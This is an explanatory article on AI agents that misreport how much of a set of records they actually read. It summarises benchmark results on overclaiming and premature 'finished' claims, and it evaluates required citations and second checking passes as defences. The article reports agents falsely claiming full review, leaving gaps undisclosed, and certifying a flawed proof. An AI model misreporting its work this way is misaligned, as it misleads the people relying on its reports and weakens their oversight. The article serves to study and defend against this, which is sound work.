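# Required citations and a second checking pass as ways to expose records an AI agent did not read

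## How an agent can report on records it never read

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a short request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, for example for the contents of one file or for every line in a folder that contains a given word. The software, usually called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes another request, repeating this until it writes its answer. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can draw only on its context window. This is a limited length of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), that holds the instructions, the earlier tool calls and their results.

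People often ask agents to review a set of contracts, support tickets, source files or transcripts and report what is wrong with them. Each item is a record, and the manifest is the full list of record identifiers, made before the review by something other than the agent. The person who asked usually sees only the final report, but the harness can keep a tool-call log of every file opened, every search run and the text that each one returned.

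Software logs each tool call as it happens. The model writes the report afterwards, the same way it writes any other text, and no step in the basic loop checks the report against the log. An agent can therefore write "I reviewed all the files" after opening a third of them, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that it is false.

### Listed, touched, read, understood

The word "reviewed" can describe a record in any of four states. A record is *listed* once the agent has seen its name, such as in a directory listing. It is *touched* once at least one line that occurs in no other record has entered the context window. It is *read in full* once every line has entered the context window. It is *understood* once the agent has taken from the text what the task needed, such as the fact that a clause on page three contradicts one on page nine.

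Coverage is the share of records in the manifest whose content reached the agent. It can be measured from a log that contains the returned text, but the log doesn't show whether the agent understood that text. Experimenters test understanding indirectly, by planting a defect in the records and checking whether the report mentions it.

An agent can search files without reading them. If it searches 500 files for the word "password" and gets back lines from twelve, it has seen only those lines. It also knows that the word does not occur in the other 488 files, provided the tool returned every match. The agent can then truthfully report "I searched all 500 files", but a hurried reader will take this to mean that it read them all.

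### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the gap between what agents say they read and what they did read. The researchers built OverclaimBench, a suite of five file-review tasks that each ask for a one-page brief. They ran twelve models on it and compared what each agent wrote about its reading with its log.

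| Scenario | What the agent must judge | Files scored | Tokens in the workspace | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Main risks in a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | Security of a cloud configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release check | Whether a payments service can ship | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Proof review | Whether a set of lemmas is ready to sign off | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
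| Sprint planning | Which backlog items a software team must do next | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

The smallest context window among the eight proprietary models holds 500,000 tokens, and even the proof review fills only about three quarters of that, so none of those agents can have skipped files because the material would not fit. Smyth and colleagues leave open whether context limits played some part for the four open-weight models. Each proprietary model ran in its vendor's own command-line program, and the open-weight models all ran in Claude Code. There were 20 runs per model and scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which leaves 1,140 runs.

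The prompts applied no pressure and contained no instruction to hide anything. They also included a request for the agent to state how it had scoped its review, so the agent had been invited to mention every gap it left undisclosed. Because every prompt included this request, the experiment cannot show how much worse the reports would have been without it.

The team judged what an agent had read only by the text that tools returned, including text returned to any helper agents. It counted a file as touched when at least one line unique to that file appeared in this text; a file name or a command alone did not count. For each planted defect, the team wrote down in advance the exact lines needed to spot it, and counted the defect as read only if all those lines had reached the agent. One planted defect is a fraud alarm with its response action switched off. Another is a batch endpoint that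 checks permission only for the first account and then posts every row.

The team used a model, Claude Opus 4.8, for the one step that needed judgement, which was deciding what each report claimed. The model was given the agent's report and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the log. It sorted the incomplete runs into overclaims, omissions and admissions. In an overclaim, the report states that the agent read everything when it did not. In an omission, the report does not make that false claim outright but leaves the gap undisclosed. In an admission, the report discloses the gap.

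Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of these incomplete runs, 409 (52.8%) ended in an overclaim, 213 (27.5%) in an omission and 152 (19.6%) in an admission. Smyth and colleagues classify both overclaims and omissions as misleading, so they count 80.4% of incomplete runs as misleading. Across models, this rate ranged from 59.0% (Claude Opus 5) to 96.2% (GPT-5.6-luna).

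Models differ in how their reports mislead. When Claude Opus 5 had not read every record, it always either admitted the gap or claimed a full reading. Grok 4.6 claimed a full reading in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and was vague in 54. A reader who watches for false claims of a full reading would catch most of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports but few of Grok 4.6's.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 modules and described its reading as "not a sample". It missed the defect, which was in one of the 46 modules it had not opened. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", though it had read from only 136. Its statement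 was accurate, because a program can compile a file without showing the agent any of the contents.

The 67.9% figure understates how often agents failed to read everything, because a file counts as touched even if the agent read only part of it. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines.

On these tasks, agents missed far more defects because they had not read all the evidence than because they overlooked a defect in what they had read. They reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all its evidence had reached them, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of it had not. These two rates and the study's 3,420 defect checks imply that about four in five of the missed defects were ones whose evidence never fully reached the agent.

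Sometimes, though, a model does fail to notice a defect. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that certified the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without flagging the change, then asserted that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one in the file that had none. The team suggests, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the text.

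Overclaiming runs missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. This difference does not show that overclaiming caused the extra misses, because the agents were not assigned to overclaim, the scenarios differ in difficulty, and runs that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%). Admitting a gap does not find defects, but it warns the reader that some may remain.

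Smyth and colleagues acknowledge limits on how far their rates generalise. They used only five scenarios, shaped mainly through trials with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its vendor. They also made the scenarios demanding on purpose, because simpler sets of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The 67.9% therefore describes long and tedious reviews and probably overstates the rate for short ones. The model judge is a smaller concern. It judged each incomplete run eight times and was unanimous 91.1% of the time, with most of the disagreement over the line between overclaim and omission. However, this repetition tests only consistency, since the judge could make the same mistake each time.

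### Measurements from other kinds of work

A second benchmark, *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), tests agents acting for patients in 47 simulated cases built from real ones. The agents handle tasks such as finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting the prescription and ordering the device. An agent can take up to 150 actions and ends the case itself by calling a "finish" tool. Of 1,974 runs across 14 models, 1,053 left required outcomes undone. In 744 of these (71%), the agent had called "finish"; only 219 ran into the action limit.

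Reviewers who could not see the grades then read the closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not completed the case. The OverclaimBench figures use a different base, since Smyth and colleagues count overclaims as a share of all incomplete runs. Calculated that way, the 32% becomes about 22%, well under their 52.8%. The labels are also less certain, because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and others had to settle the disputes. Still, even in a different harness and with no files to review, agents stopped early and wrote summaries that did not show it.

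Both of these are tests, but Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Most of these reports describe changes to software, not reviews, so the figure is weak evidence about coverage. In a separate collection of 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then retracted or corrected, the most common type was overstated completeness (110 claims), in which the agent declared a whole set done when some identified part of it was not.

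The errors also seem to lean toward overstating completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers can mostly trust an admitted gap and should focus their checking on claims of completeness.

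### Why records go unread, and why the report hides it

The agent leaves records unread, and its report does not say so. A cause of one failure need not cause the other.

Early stopping is the best-documented candidate for the first, although it comes close to restating the result. In every OverclaimBench run and most of the incomplete BABA-Bench runs, the agent stopped on its own. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, saw an extreme form in simulated online shops. In their hardest setting, a shop lists 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. When the shop promoted its own favourites, GPT-5.6-Sol failed in all 50 episodes, each time stopping on page one and buying something acceptable. With a neutral listing, the same model bought the best product 90% of the time. Agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed episodes, so the statement was a poor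 guide to how far they had looked. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a related result from another benchmark, SeekBench, where search agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of the runs examined.

Stopping at a good enough option is often sensible in shopping but not in a review, because the request was for all the records and the unread ones may contain the faults.

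An agent may also miss records because its tools cut their output. It might print fifty files with one command and receive only part of the result. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes typical limits: 2,000 lines for a file read, 50 matches for a search, and only the first and last 10,000 characters of long command output. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined seven frameworks and found one that keeps only the first 500 characters of a serialized result, another that deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters, and three that do not cut results at all. *AT-AT* (2026), on the automatic improvement of tools, shows a search tool whose original description did not mention its cap of 100 matches. An agent using it could mistake a partial list for a complete one.

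It is unclear how much truncated output explains. *TurnCost* (2026) found truncation markers in only 0.92% of 56,164 tool results, but these were spread across 367 of 600 runs. Agents often responded to a visible cut by narrowing the query. They did so in 76.9% of next actions when the harness added advice on how to recover, and in 44.0% when it gave only a notice. Narrowing helps an agent find a single bug, but a reviewer who narrows the search still lacks the remaining records. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) summarises work by Petrova and colleagues showing that agents rarely ask for the rest of an over-long response. Smyth and colleagues do not list truncated output among their explanations, so any link to the untouched files in OverclaimBench is an inference.

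The leading explanation for misleading reports is how agents are trained. Developers train agents partly by rewarding runs that a grader rates well. If the grader sees a confident summary but not the log, a report that discloses a gap may score below one that claims completeness, and training then pushes agents towards claiming completeness. Smyth and colleagues propose this explanation and a variant in which the grader is not fooled. In the variant, training tasks were short enough that agents always did the work they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only on longer jobs. The team states that it tested neither explanation, so both are conjecture about OverclaimBench, though they have some support from elsewhere. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded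 successful-looking attempts, and it responded by training on impossible tasks with a reward for honestly admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change and still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, so either the fix does not transfer to long reviews or the cause lies partly elsewhere. More reading does not solve the problem either, since in a controlled comparison agents that had to delegate to helper agents covered more files but disclosed the remaining gaps no better.

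### Two directions of checking

Someone who receives such a report can check it in two directions, which financial auditors call vouching and tracing. *Vouching* starts from an entry in the accounts, such as a sale, and looks for the document behind it, such as an invoice. It catches entries that have no support. *Tracing* starts from a document, such as a delivery note, and looks for the matching entry in the accounts. It catches transactions that the accounts leave out. An auditor who only vouches can pass a ledger that omits half the year's sales, because the missing sales can't appear in a sample drawn from the ledger.

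An agent's review can be checked in the same two directions. A claim-to-record check starts from a finding in the report and tests whether its source supports it, as in vouching. A record-to-claim check starts from a record in the manifest and tests whether the report dealt with it, as in tracing.

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to review 200 records, 30 of which contain a fault. The agent opens 140 records, including 21 of the faulty ones. It reports 18 faults, all correctly, and then writes that it reviewed all 200 records.

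| | Fault, reported | Fault, not reported | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 | 3 | 119 | 140 |
| Never opened | 0 | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 170 | 200 |

The agent opens 70% of the records, leaving 60 unopened. Its report misses 12 of the 30 faults, nine of them because the agent never opened the record. Checking the 18 findings against their sources confirms all of them, but it doesn't reveal the 60 unopened records because no finding cites them.

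The sentence "I reviewed all 200" is also a claim that a checker could try to verify. This takes evidence about each of the 200 records, so the checker has to start from the manifest. It can match 18 records to findings, but the report contains nothing about the other 182. The agent opened 122 of these and saw no faults, though three had them. It never opened the other 60. With only the report and the manifest, the checker cannot tell which of the 182 records the agent opened.

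## The case for requiring a source for every claim

The company that ordered that review has one sentence about coverage and no way to test it. Forced citation replaces that sentence with something testable by requiring the agent to attach to each statement the identifier of the record behind it, the place in that record and a few words copied from there. Finding a fault takes reading and judgement, but a program can search a record for the quoted words in a fraction of a second, so someone who could never repeat the review can still test every citation in it.

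A missing citation is also informative, because a list of citations has a visible gap wherever the agent had nothing to quote. A general sentence can cover both opened and unopened records without showing which are which.

There is also an argument from incentives. Smyth and colleagues observe that as a task grows tedious, finishing it becomes more expensive while claiming to have finished it stays cheap. A required quotation makes the claim more expensive, since the agent can reliably get the words only from the record. A looser request seems too weak: the OverclaimBench prompts asked for an account of scope, and four in five incomplete runs still misled. But Smyth and colleagues did not test a prompt that required citations, so how far the stricter demand would have lowered that rate is a matter of inference. (BS-Bench, which they cite, audits a related rule, that the agent open files one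 at a time.)

### Origins in question answering

Researchers first asked language models for sources in order to catch invented facts. In 2021 a group at Google proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Roughly, a statement meets it if a reader could truthfully put "according to this source" in front of it. In 2022 DeepMind introduced GopherCite, a model trained to support its answers with verbatim quotes. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, automatically checked whether the cited passages fully supported each statement and whether each citation was needed.

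The models in those experiments are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The direction of the check matters more here. All three projects use vouching, which starts from a sentence in the answer and looks for its support, rather than starting from a list of documents the model was supposed to have read.

Later work moved from single sentences to whole tasks. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, describe two examples. RAGChecker, from 2024, breaks an answer into claims and tests each against the retrieved documents. Mind2Web 2, from 2025, uses a judge model to split the task into a tree of requirements and check whether the cited source supports each claim. Ko and colleagues argue that such methods are still poor at establishing whether *all* the requirements on an answer have evidence, which in a review of records is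 the question of coverage.

### The procedure

A version of forced citation that addresses coverage has five steps.

1. **Fix the manifest.** A person or a script has to write it, because an agent that overlooks a folder would leave the folder off the list as well.

2. **Require an identifier, a location and a short verbatim quotation for each claim.** The location can be a line, a page or a paragraph. A fault that appears only when one compares two files needs a quotation from each. A count, such as "14 contracts have no liability cap", has no sentence to quote, so the agent must list the 14 contracts.

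3. **Test each citation by program.** The program checks that the identifier is on the manifest and that the record contains the quotation at the stated place.

4. **Return failures to the agent with a reason.** "No such record" and "quotation not found" call for different repairs. The agent may correct the citation, go back to the record or withdraw the claim.

5. **Subtract the cited records from the manifest.** What remains is the list of records for which the report contains no evidence at all.

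The third step is difficult because a scanned contract may turn "clause" into "c1ause", or a word processor may curl the quotation marks, and a program that requires an exact match will then reject true findings. The documentation page *Document review & citations, end to end* describes how LQ.AI, a contract-review product, handles this by testing in stages. The software first looks for an exact match. If that fails, it standardizes spacing and quotation marks, corrects common scanning errors, and accepts a similarity score of at least 95 out of 100. Neither of these stages uses a language model. If the citation still fails, one model, or several in parallel, judges whether the source supports the claim in different wording. The software does not store a citation that fails every stage, and the user interface treats a missing citation as a sign that the claim is unverified. The page is the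 vendor's description of its own design and does not measure how well it works.

### When the quotation is real but proves nothing

A program can establish that quoted words appear in a source, but not that they support the claim. Ko and colleagues give an example in which a search agent had to find a rabbi who had worked for two particular congregations, one in Philadelphia and one in Connecticut. The agent answered Stephen Fuchs, but the correct answer was Abraham Feldman, who had worked for both. The agent's search results mentioned Fuchs with the Philadelphia congregation only because he had officiated at a wedding. A quotation from that passage would pass a text search without showing that he had worked for the congregation.

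Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system that checks for both problems. Their system, Sauron, is itself an agent, and it grades recorded runs of other agents against a list of criteria. One criterion might be that the total in a saved spending report matches the account data that the agent retrieved. Sauron can look things up in the log of the run and in the files and data that the run left behind, but it may not rely on anything it finds until it has submitted it as a triple

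$$a = (x, t, \ell)$$

where *x* is the claim, *t* the type of evidence and *ℓ* the locator, meaning the exact place to look. For the claim that a user's savings goal is $20,000, the type is "value in the final state" and the locator is the path to the stored number.

The verifier first fetches whatever the locator points to and rejects the claim if it finds nothing there. The next check depends on the type of claim. A program checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. A separate model call checks whether the source supports an interpretive claim, such as that a report attributes overspending to one-off purchases. This call receives only the claim and the cited text, so the reasoning that led Sauron to the claim can't affect its decision. The verifier returns rejected claims to Sauron with a reason, and another step accepts a verdict only if verified claims support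 it.

Sanayei and colleagues tested the grader Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs that people had already graded. Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 when running on GPT-5.6 Sol, against 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest of four rival graders. F1 is a score that combines missed failures and false alarms, with 1 as perfect. Sauron also had the highest F1 on each of the seven other models they tried. They then planted faults in recorded runs, including claims of actions that the agent had never taken, and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean versions. Two of the rivals were given the complete log and caught 74% and 84% of the faults, with false alarms on 7% and 13% of the clean versions, which suggests that a grader can misjudge the evidence even when it has all of it.

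The team also switched off parts of Sauron one at a time, which helps isolate the effect of citations in a way that comparing whole systems can't. When Sauron accepted every claim whose cited source existed, without checking support, F1 fell by 0.03. Removing only the model's check on interpretive claims lowered F1 by the same amount. Removing only the exact comparisons caused no measurable drop, since the model could judge exact claims too and the test set contained few of them. Hiding the log lowered F1 by 0.15.

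Checking the sources brought a modest gain, and access to the log brought a much larger one. Every variant kept the locator requirement, so the experiment measures the value of checking citations but not the value of requiring them. The planted faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones. On a separate collection of real agent errors, Sauron on the same model located 73% of the annotated errors in general-assistant runs and 43% in software runs, still well above the competing systems.

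Citations also leave room for dispute over what a request means. Sauron disagreed with the human graders on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about the evidence.

### Citing findings or citing every record

Sauron's method strengthens the test of what a report contains. The fifth step, subtraction, deals with what the report leaves out, and its result depends on which statements need a citation.

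*Claim-level citation* attaches a source to each finding. In the example, all 18 citations pass. Removing the 18 cited records from the full 200 leaves 182, of which the agent opened 122 and did not open 60, with nothing to tell them apart. These 182 records include all 12 unreported faults, so they are a better place to look than the full 200.

This mixture makes a follow-up less effective. Suppose the company has time to reopen ten of the 182 records at random, and its reviewer recognises every fault. The chance of finding at least one of the 12 missed faults is

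$$1 - \binom{170}{10} \Big/ \binom{182}{10} \approx 0.50.$$

If the company knew which 60 records the agent had not opened, it could draw its sample of ten from those. Nine of the 60 contain a fault, so the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty record would rise to about 83%.

Under *record-level citation*, the agent must provide an entry with evidence for every record on the manifest, including those where it found nothing. It must now write 200 entries, and it can handle the 60 records it skipped in three ways.

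| What the agent does about the 60 | Entries that pass | What the reader learns | Faults still unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens them | 200 | The agent has seen some text from every record | About 4 |
| Leaves them blank | 140 | Which 60 records have no evidence | 12, nine of them in the 60 |
| Invents quotations | 140 | Which 60 quotations failed | 12, nine of them in the 60 |

The "about 4" is an estimate based on the agent reporting faults in the newly opened records at the same rate as before, 18 out of 21. In the other two rows the agent finds no more faults, but the reader gets the identifiers of the 60 records and can send the agent back to them. Record-level citation is therefore the stronger form of the proposal, because it doesn't rely on the agent to report a gap.

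The table is also based on the assumption that invented quotations fail. But contracts written from one template share most of their sentences, so an agent that has read one could quote accurately from the rest without reading them. The program should therefore reject any quotation that also occurs in another record.

Clean records pose a more basic difficulty, because an agent can support a finding by quoting the record, but no sentence in a contract supports the statement that the contract contains no fault. A quotation in a clean entry shows only that some of the record's text reached the agent. One command that prints a distinctive line from each file would supply 200 passing quotations. Sanayei and colleagues apply a strict rule that a search without matches, or a view that cuts off part of the text, does not show that something is missing from the part nobody examined. By that standard,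 a citation for every record shows that the agent retrieved some text from each one, but not how much it read. The agent may also have added a quotation after judging the record clean.

### Refusing to accept an incomplete list

If the subtraction runs while the agent is still working, the software can prevent the agent from finishing until every item has an entry. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a gate of this kind. Someone other than the agent lists the answers the task requires. To finish, the agent must submit a value for each answer, along with the logged tool results the value is based on and any calculation applied to them. A program then checks that no answer is missing, that the tool results exist and concern the right thing, and that repeating the calculation gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent receives the reasons and has to continue.

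Liu took 36 synthetic tasks with correct and complete answers and made eight faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of fault. The gate rejected all 288 faulty answers and accepted all 36 original ones. An existing completion checker accepted 252 of the faulty answers. A language model that could see the whole log accepted 56 of them and rejected half of the original answers. Liu designed the faults to match known requirements for completion, so the perfect score shows that the gate works as intended but does not show whether it would catch faults nobody thought of.

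The most relevant result for unread records comes from a variant of the gate. One of the eight faults was an answer with a required part left out. Liu removed the check that caught these omissions by comparing each answer with an independent list, and kept all the others. The gate then accepted all 36 incomplete answers, because everything left in them was correct and well supported, and thorough vouching found nothing wrong.

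Liu also ran the gate on live agents. In 66 runs that started from an incomplete state, the gate never let an agent finish prematurely, while the comparison controller did so 40 times. But the gate led to only slightly more supported answers: 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller, counting another 66 runs that started from a complete state. The agents had only three extra tool calls to make up what was missing.

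File reviews may be an easier case. In BABA-Bench, Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that agents leave patients' cases unfinished mainly because they do not find the route to the missing outcome. When a file's entry is empty, the route is obvious. *StructAgent* (2026) gives one example of this kind of task, in which an agent had to fill in the host cities of three conferences over seven years. The auditor rejected a claim of completion when 8 of the 21 cells were full and accepted one when all 21 were.

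Liu's tasks were synthetic, and the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The gate also depends on complete inputs, because no later check will catch a requirement missing from the list or a record missing from the manifest. The design also relies on more than forced citation, since the program can verify the tool results the agent cites only because a trustworthy log of them exists.

### Showing the agent what remains open

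A gate works at the end of a run, but Ko and colleagues tested whether it helps to show the agent a running account of what it has and has not verified. They collected 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three separate conditions, like the one about the rabbi. They call an answer, even a correct one, *underverified* if the agent commits to it while the search results contradict or fail to support at least one condition.

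They found four ways agents arrive at such answers. In a *bare assertion*, the agent states that a condition holds without any evidence. In an *overlooked refutation*, it finds evidence against a condition but does not react to it. In *stagnation*, it repeats fruitless searches until it gives up and answers. In a *premature exit*, it stops without addressing one or more conditions. Leaving a record unopened resembles a premature exit, and claiming to have read it resembles a bare assertion.

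The team's tool, LiveLedger, uses a language model to update a table after each search. For each candidate answer, the table shows which conditions the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves unknown. The agent sees the table before deciding what to do next.

| Agent | Correct answers, without → with LiveLedger | Underverified answers, without → with LiveLedger |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct on gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% |
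| ReAct on gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |

ReAct is a standard loop of reasoning and tool use, and Tongyi DeepResearch is a model trained specifically for long searches. The other two agents did not show the large gain seen in the first row. In the third row, this may be partly because the smaller gpt-oss-20b maintained the table for Tongyi DeepResearch.

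Ko and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy on gpt-oss-120b. Whenever the agent was about to answer, the software stopped it, up to three times, and reminded it to check whether it had verified all the conditions. The reminder alone lowered underverified answers to 52.9%, nearly as far as LiveLedger did, but raised correct answers only to 41.3%. It mostly led the agent to complete the evidence for answers it already had right, while the table also helped the agent drop wrong candidates and look for others.

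The figures for underverified answers warrant some caution because gpt-oss-120b also graded them. In the first row, the same model kept the table and later judged whether the conditions had support, so some of the improvement could come from the model repeating its earlier judgments. In a human check of 30 cases, individual annotators agreed with the grader 93% of the time. The gain in correct answers doesn't have this problem, because a different model judged those answers against known solutions.

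The most informative result for forced citation is that LiveLedger changed how runs failed. With it, gpt-oss-120b exited early in about a third of runs, down from 60%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b also exited early less often, but it made more bare assertions. Of its runs that had exited early without LiveLedger, 34 had no failures with it and 29 stagnated. Ko and colleagues saw a similar shift when they compared agents without LiveLedger: Tongyi DeepResearch exited early less often than ReAct on gpt-oss-20b (33% against 55%) but made more bare assertions (20% against 7%). An agent that has to account for every item may do the missing work, or it may write an unsupported statement instead. A review that requires 200 entries creates the same risk, so it also needs the program that looks for each quotation.

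Other systems use the list of open items to decide when the agent may stop. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), the agent may answer only when every required fact has a value and no open evidence needs or conflicts remain. *SearchAtlas* (2026) applies a similar idea to measurement, calculating the share of a question's conditions that the searches behind an answer addressed. *LedgerAgent* (2026), which records what an agent observes while handling requests, points out that no such list can certify facts the agent has not retrieved.

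The questions in Ko and colleagues' study have a handful of conditions, which fit easily into a table that the agent rereads at every step. The manifest for a file review can have hundreds of entries, and the study did not test whether an agent would work through them as readily. The models were also open-weight systems from 2025. On the other hand, LiveLedger needs a model to judge whether a search result satisfies a condition, and that judgement can be wrong, whereas a program can check whether record 147 has an entry with a matching quotation.

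## The case for a second checking pass

A program can find the empty entries in a list of 200 records, but only another reading can find faults the agent missed while reading, like the three in the invented review.

A second pass can find faults in records the first agent never read. When that agent writes its review, its context window contains its plan and the records it opened. It contains no text from the 60 records the agent skipped, so nothing there can alert the agent to the nine faults in them. A second reader who starts afresh from the manifest can go straight to those 60. This check doesn't depend on the first agent's honesty, because the same records are unread whether its report overclaims, stays vague or admits the gap, and opening them reveals the same faults.

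In OverclaimBench, agents usually reported a defect once they had read all its evidence. Giving a second agent the text the first one did not read should therefore recover much of what a partial review misses. This inference is plausible, but Smyth and colleagues did not test it by sending a second agent to the unread files.

People use "second pass" for at least four designs. The same agent can recheck its own work. A checker can compare each claim with the record it cites. In what one might call a gap review, a fresh agent reads only the records that the report does not cite. In a blind second pass, another agent reviews everything without seeing the first report, and someone then compares the two lists of findings. These designs would handle the 12 missed faults in the invented review very differently.

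| Design | Records the second pass opens | Missed faults found, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck by the same agent | Whatever it chooses to reopen | Unknown; none if it only rereads its report |
| Claim-to-record check | The 18 cited records | 0 |
| Gap review, after claim-level citation | The 182 uncited records | About 10 |
| Gap review, after record-level citation | The 60 records without a valid entry | About 8 |
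| Blind second pass that opens 140 records at random | 140 | About 7 |
| Blind second pass that opens everything | 200 | About 10 |

These estimates assume that the second reader catches faults in the records it opens at the same rate as the first, 18 out of 21. They also assume that the three faults the first reader missed are no harder to spot than the rest, which favors the second pass.

### Asking the same agent to look again

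A recheck by the same agent needs only one more message. The best-known earlier example is the method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). A model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in the draft, answers them, and revises the draft where the answers contradict it. In the method's joint version, the model writes and answers the questions together. In the factored version, it answers each question separately and without the draft in its context, so it is less likely to repeat its own mistake.

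In that method, the model answers the questions from memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the model may therefore confirm a wrong answer, especially in technical fields, and adds a step that looks up outside documents. This step helps when the draft contains a false statement. But the model still derives its questions from the draft, so if the draft never mentions 60 records, nothing in it prompts a question about them.

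Seeing the earlier conversation may also handicap a reviewer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared a model that reviewed its own work in the same session with one that reviewed only the finished product in a new session. A second review in the same session showed no clear gain over a single one (p = 0.11), while the review in a fresh session clearly beat the repeated one. The two conditions also differed in the language of the review, so the fresh start may not explain the whole difference. To find an unread record, a fresh session would need the manifest and the records as well as the finished product.

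Some practitioners get results by asking the agent to check its work. Dudek, in *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, describes an agent that wrote 261 test cases from about 7,500 lines of specifications and declared the job finished. When he told it to cross-check, it started four helper agents, which went back to the planning document and found 117 missing scenarios. Another request turned up more. But standing instructions to verify did not work for him. Four of seven experiments with different instructions scored below the best result so far, and the worst scored below using no special instruction. These are one developer's informal tests, but they fit the experiment by Ko and colleagues, in which a bare reminder to check did little to raise the number of correct answers.

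### Comparing each claim with its record

Required citations make it easy to set up a check of each claim against its record, because the report already shows where to look. But even a perfect checker would pass the invented report, despite the 60 ignored records, because it would open only the records that the findings cite.

This check can catch a finding that the record doesn't support, and recent systems do so fairly well. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific writing that decides whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it, contradicts it or doesn't settle the matter. One model first reads only the abstract. If the abstract isn't enough to decide, the software fetches the full paper and selects up to two passages close in meaning to the sentence, and another model decides from those.

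The team tested the system on SCitance, a collection of 656 claims taken from sentences in which scientists cite other papers. The system labeled 86.7% of the 91 test items correctly (reported as micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each item gets exactly one of three labels). The best single model restricted to abstracts scored 82.2%, a difference of about four sentences, and Sadeghi and colleagues advise caution. The contradicted sentences were also artificial, because a model had made them by negating real ones.

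The abstract stage settled 61 of the 91 items and got 57 right. For the other 30, the system used passages from the full paper and reached 13 correct verdicts and 7 wrong ones. It left 10 undecided, rightly in 9 cases. So even with access to the source, it was wrong on 8 of the 30 harder cases. Supplying more text did not by itself improve results, as GPT-4 did slightly worse with retrieved full-text passages (81.3) than with abstracts alone.

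Models also err in different directions. Working from abstracts in a larger part of the collection, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the sentences that the abstract did support, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled as supported 34% of the sentences that the abstract did not settle. In a file review, a checker like GPT-5.4 would send many sound findings back for more work, and one like Claude Sonnet 4.6 would let unsupported findings through. Newer models may be more accurate, but it is still worth finding out which way a checker errs when setting it up.

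In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) run a more basic test of whether a cited work exists and whether the citation describes it correctly. They took 982 real physics references, left 356 intact, corrupted details such as the year or an author's name in 300, and rewrote 326 to cite papers that do not exist. On the 792 references kept for testing, the system labelled 88.9% correctly, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 88.7. Its F1 was 98.3 for invented papers and 81.7 for corrupted details.

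The CiteCheck score does not measure whether a source supports a claim, so the two results measure different skills. A file review also avoids most of the difficulty that Khajavi and colleagues tackle. They had to search several scholarly databases to find out whether a paper exists, while a reviewer with a manifest can look up the identifier. The advantage of looking things up still carries over to file review. Web search alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 68.7 to 81.2 on the same test.

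### Ten claimed fixes

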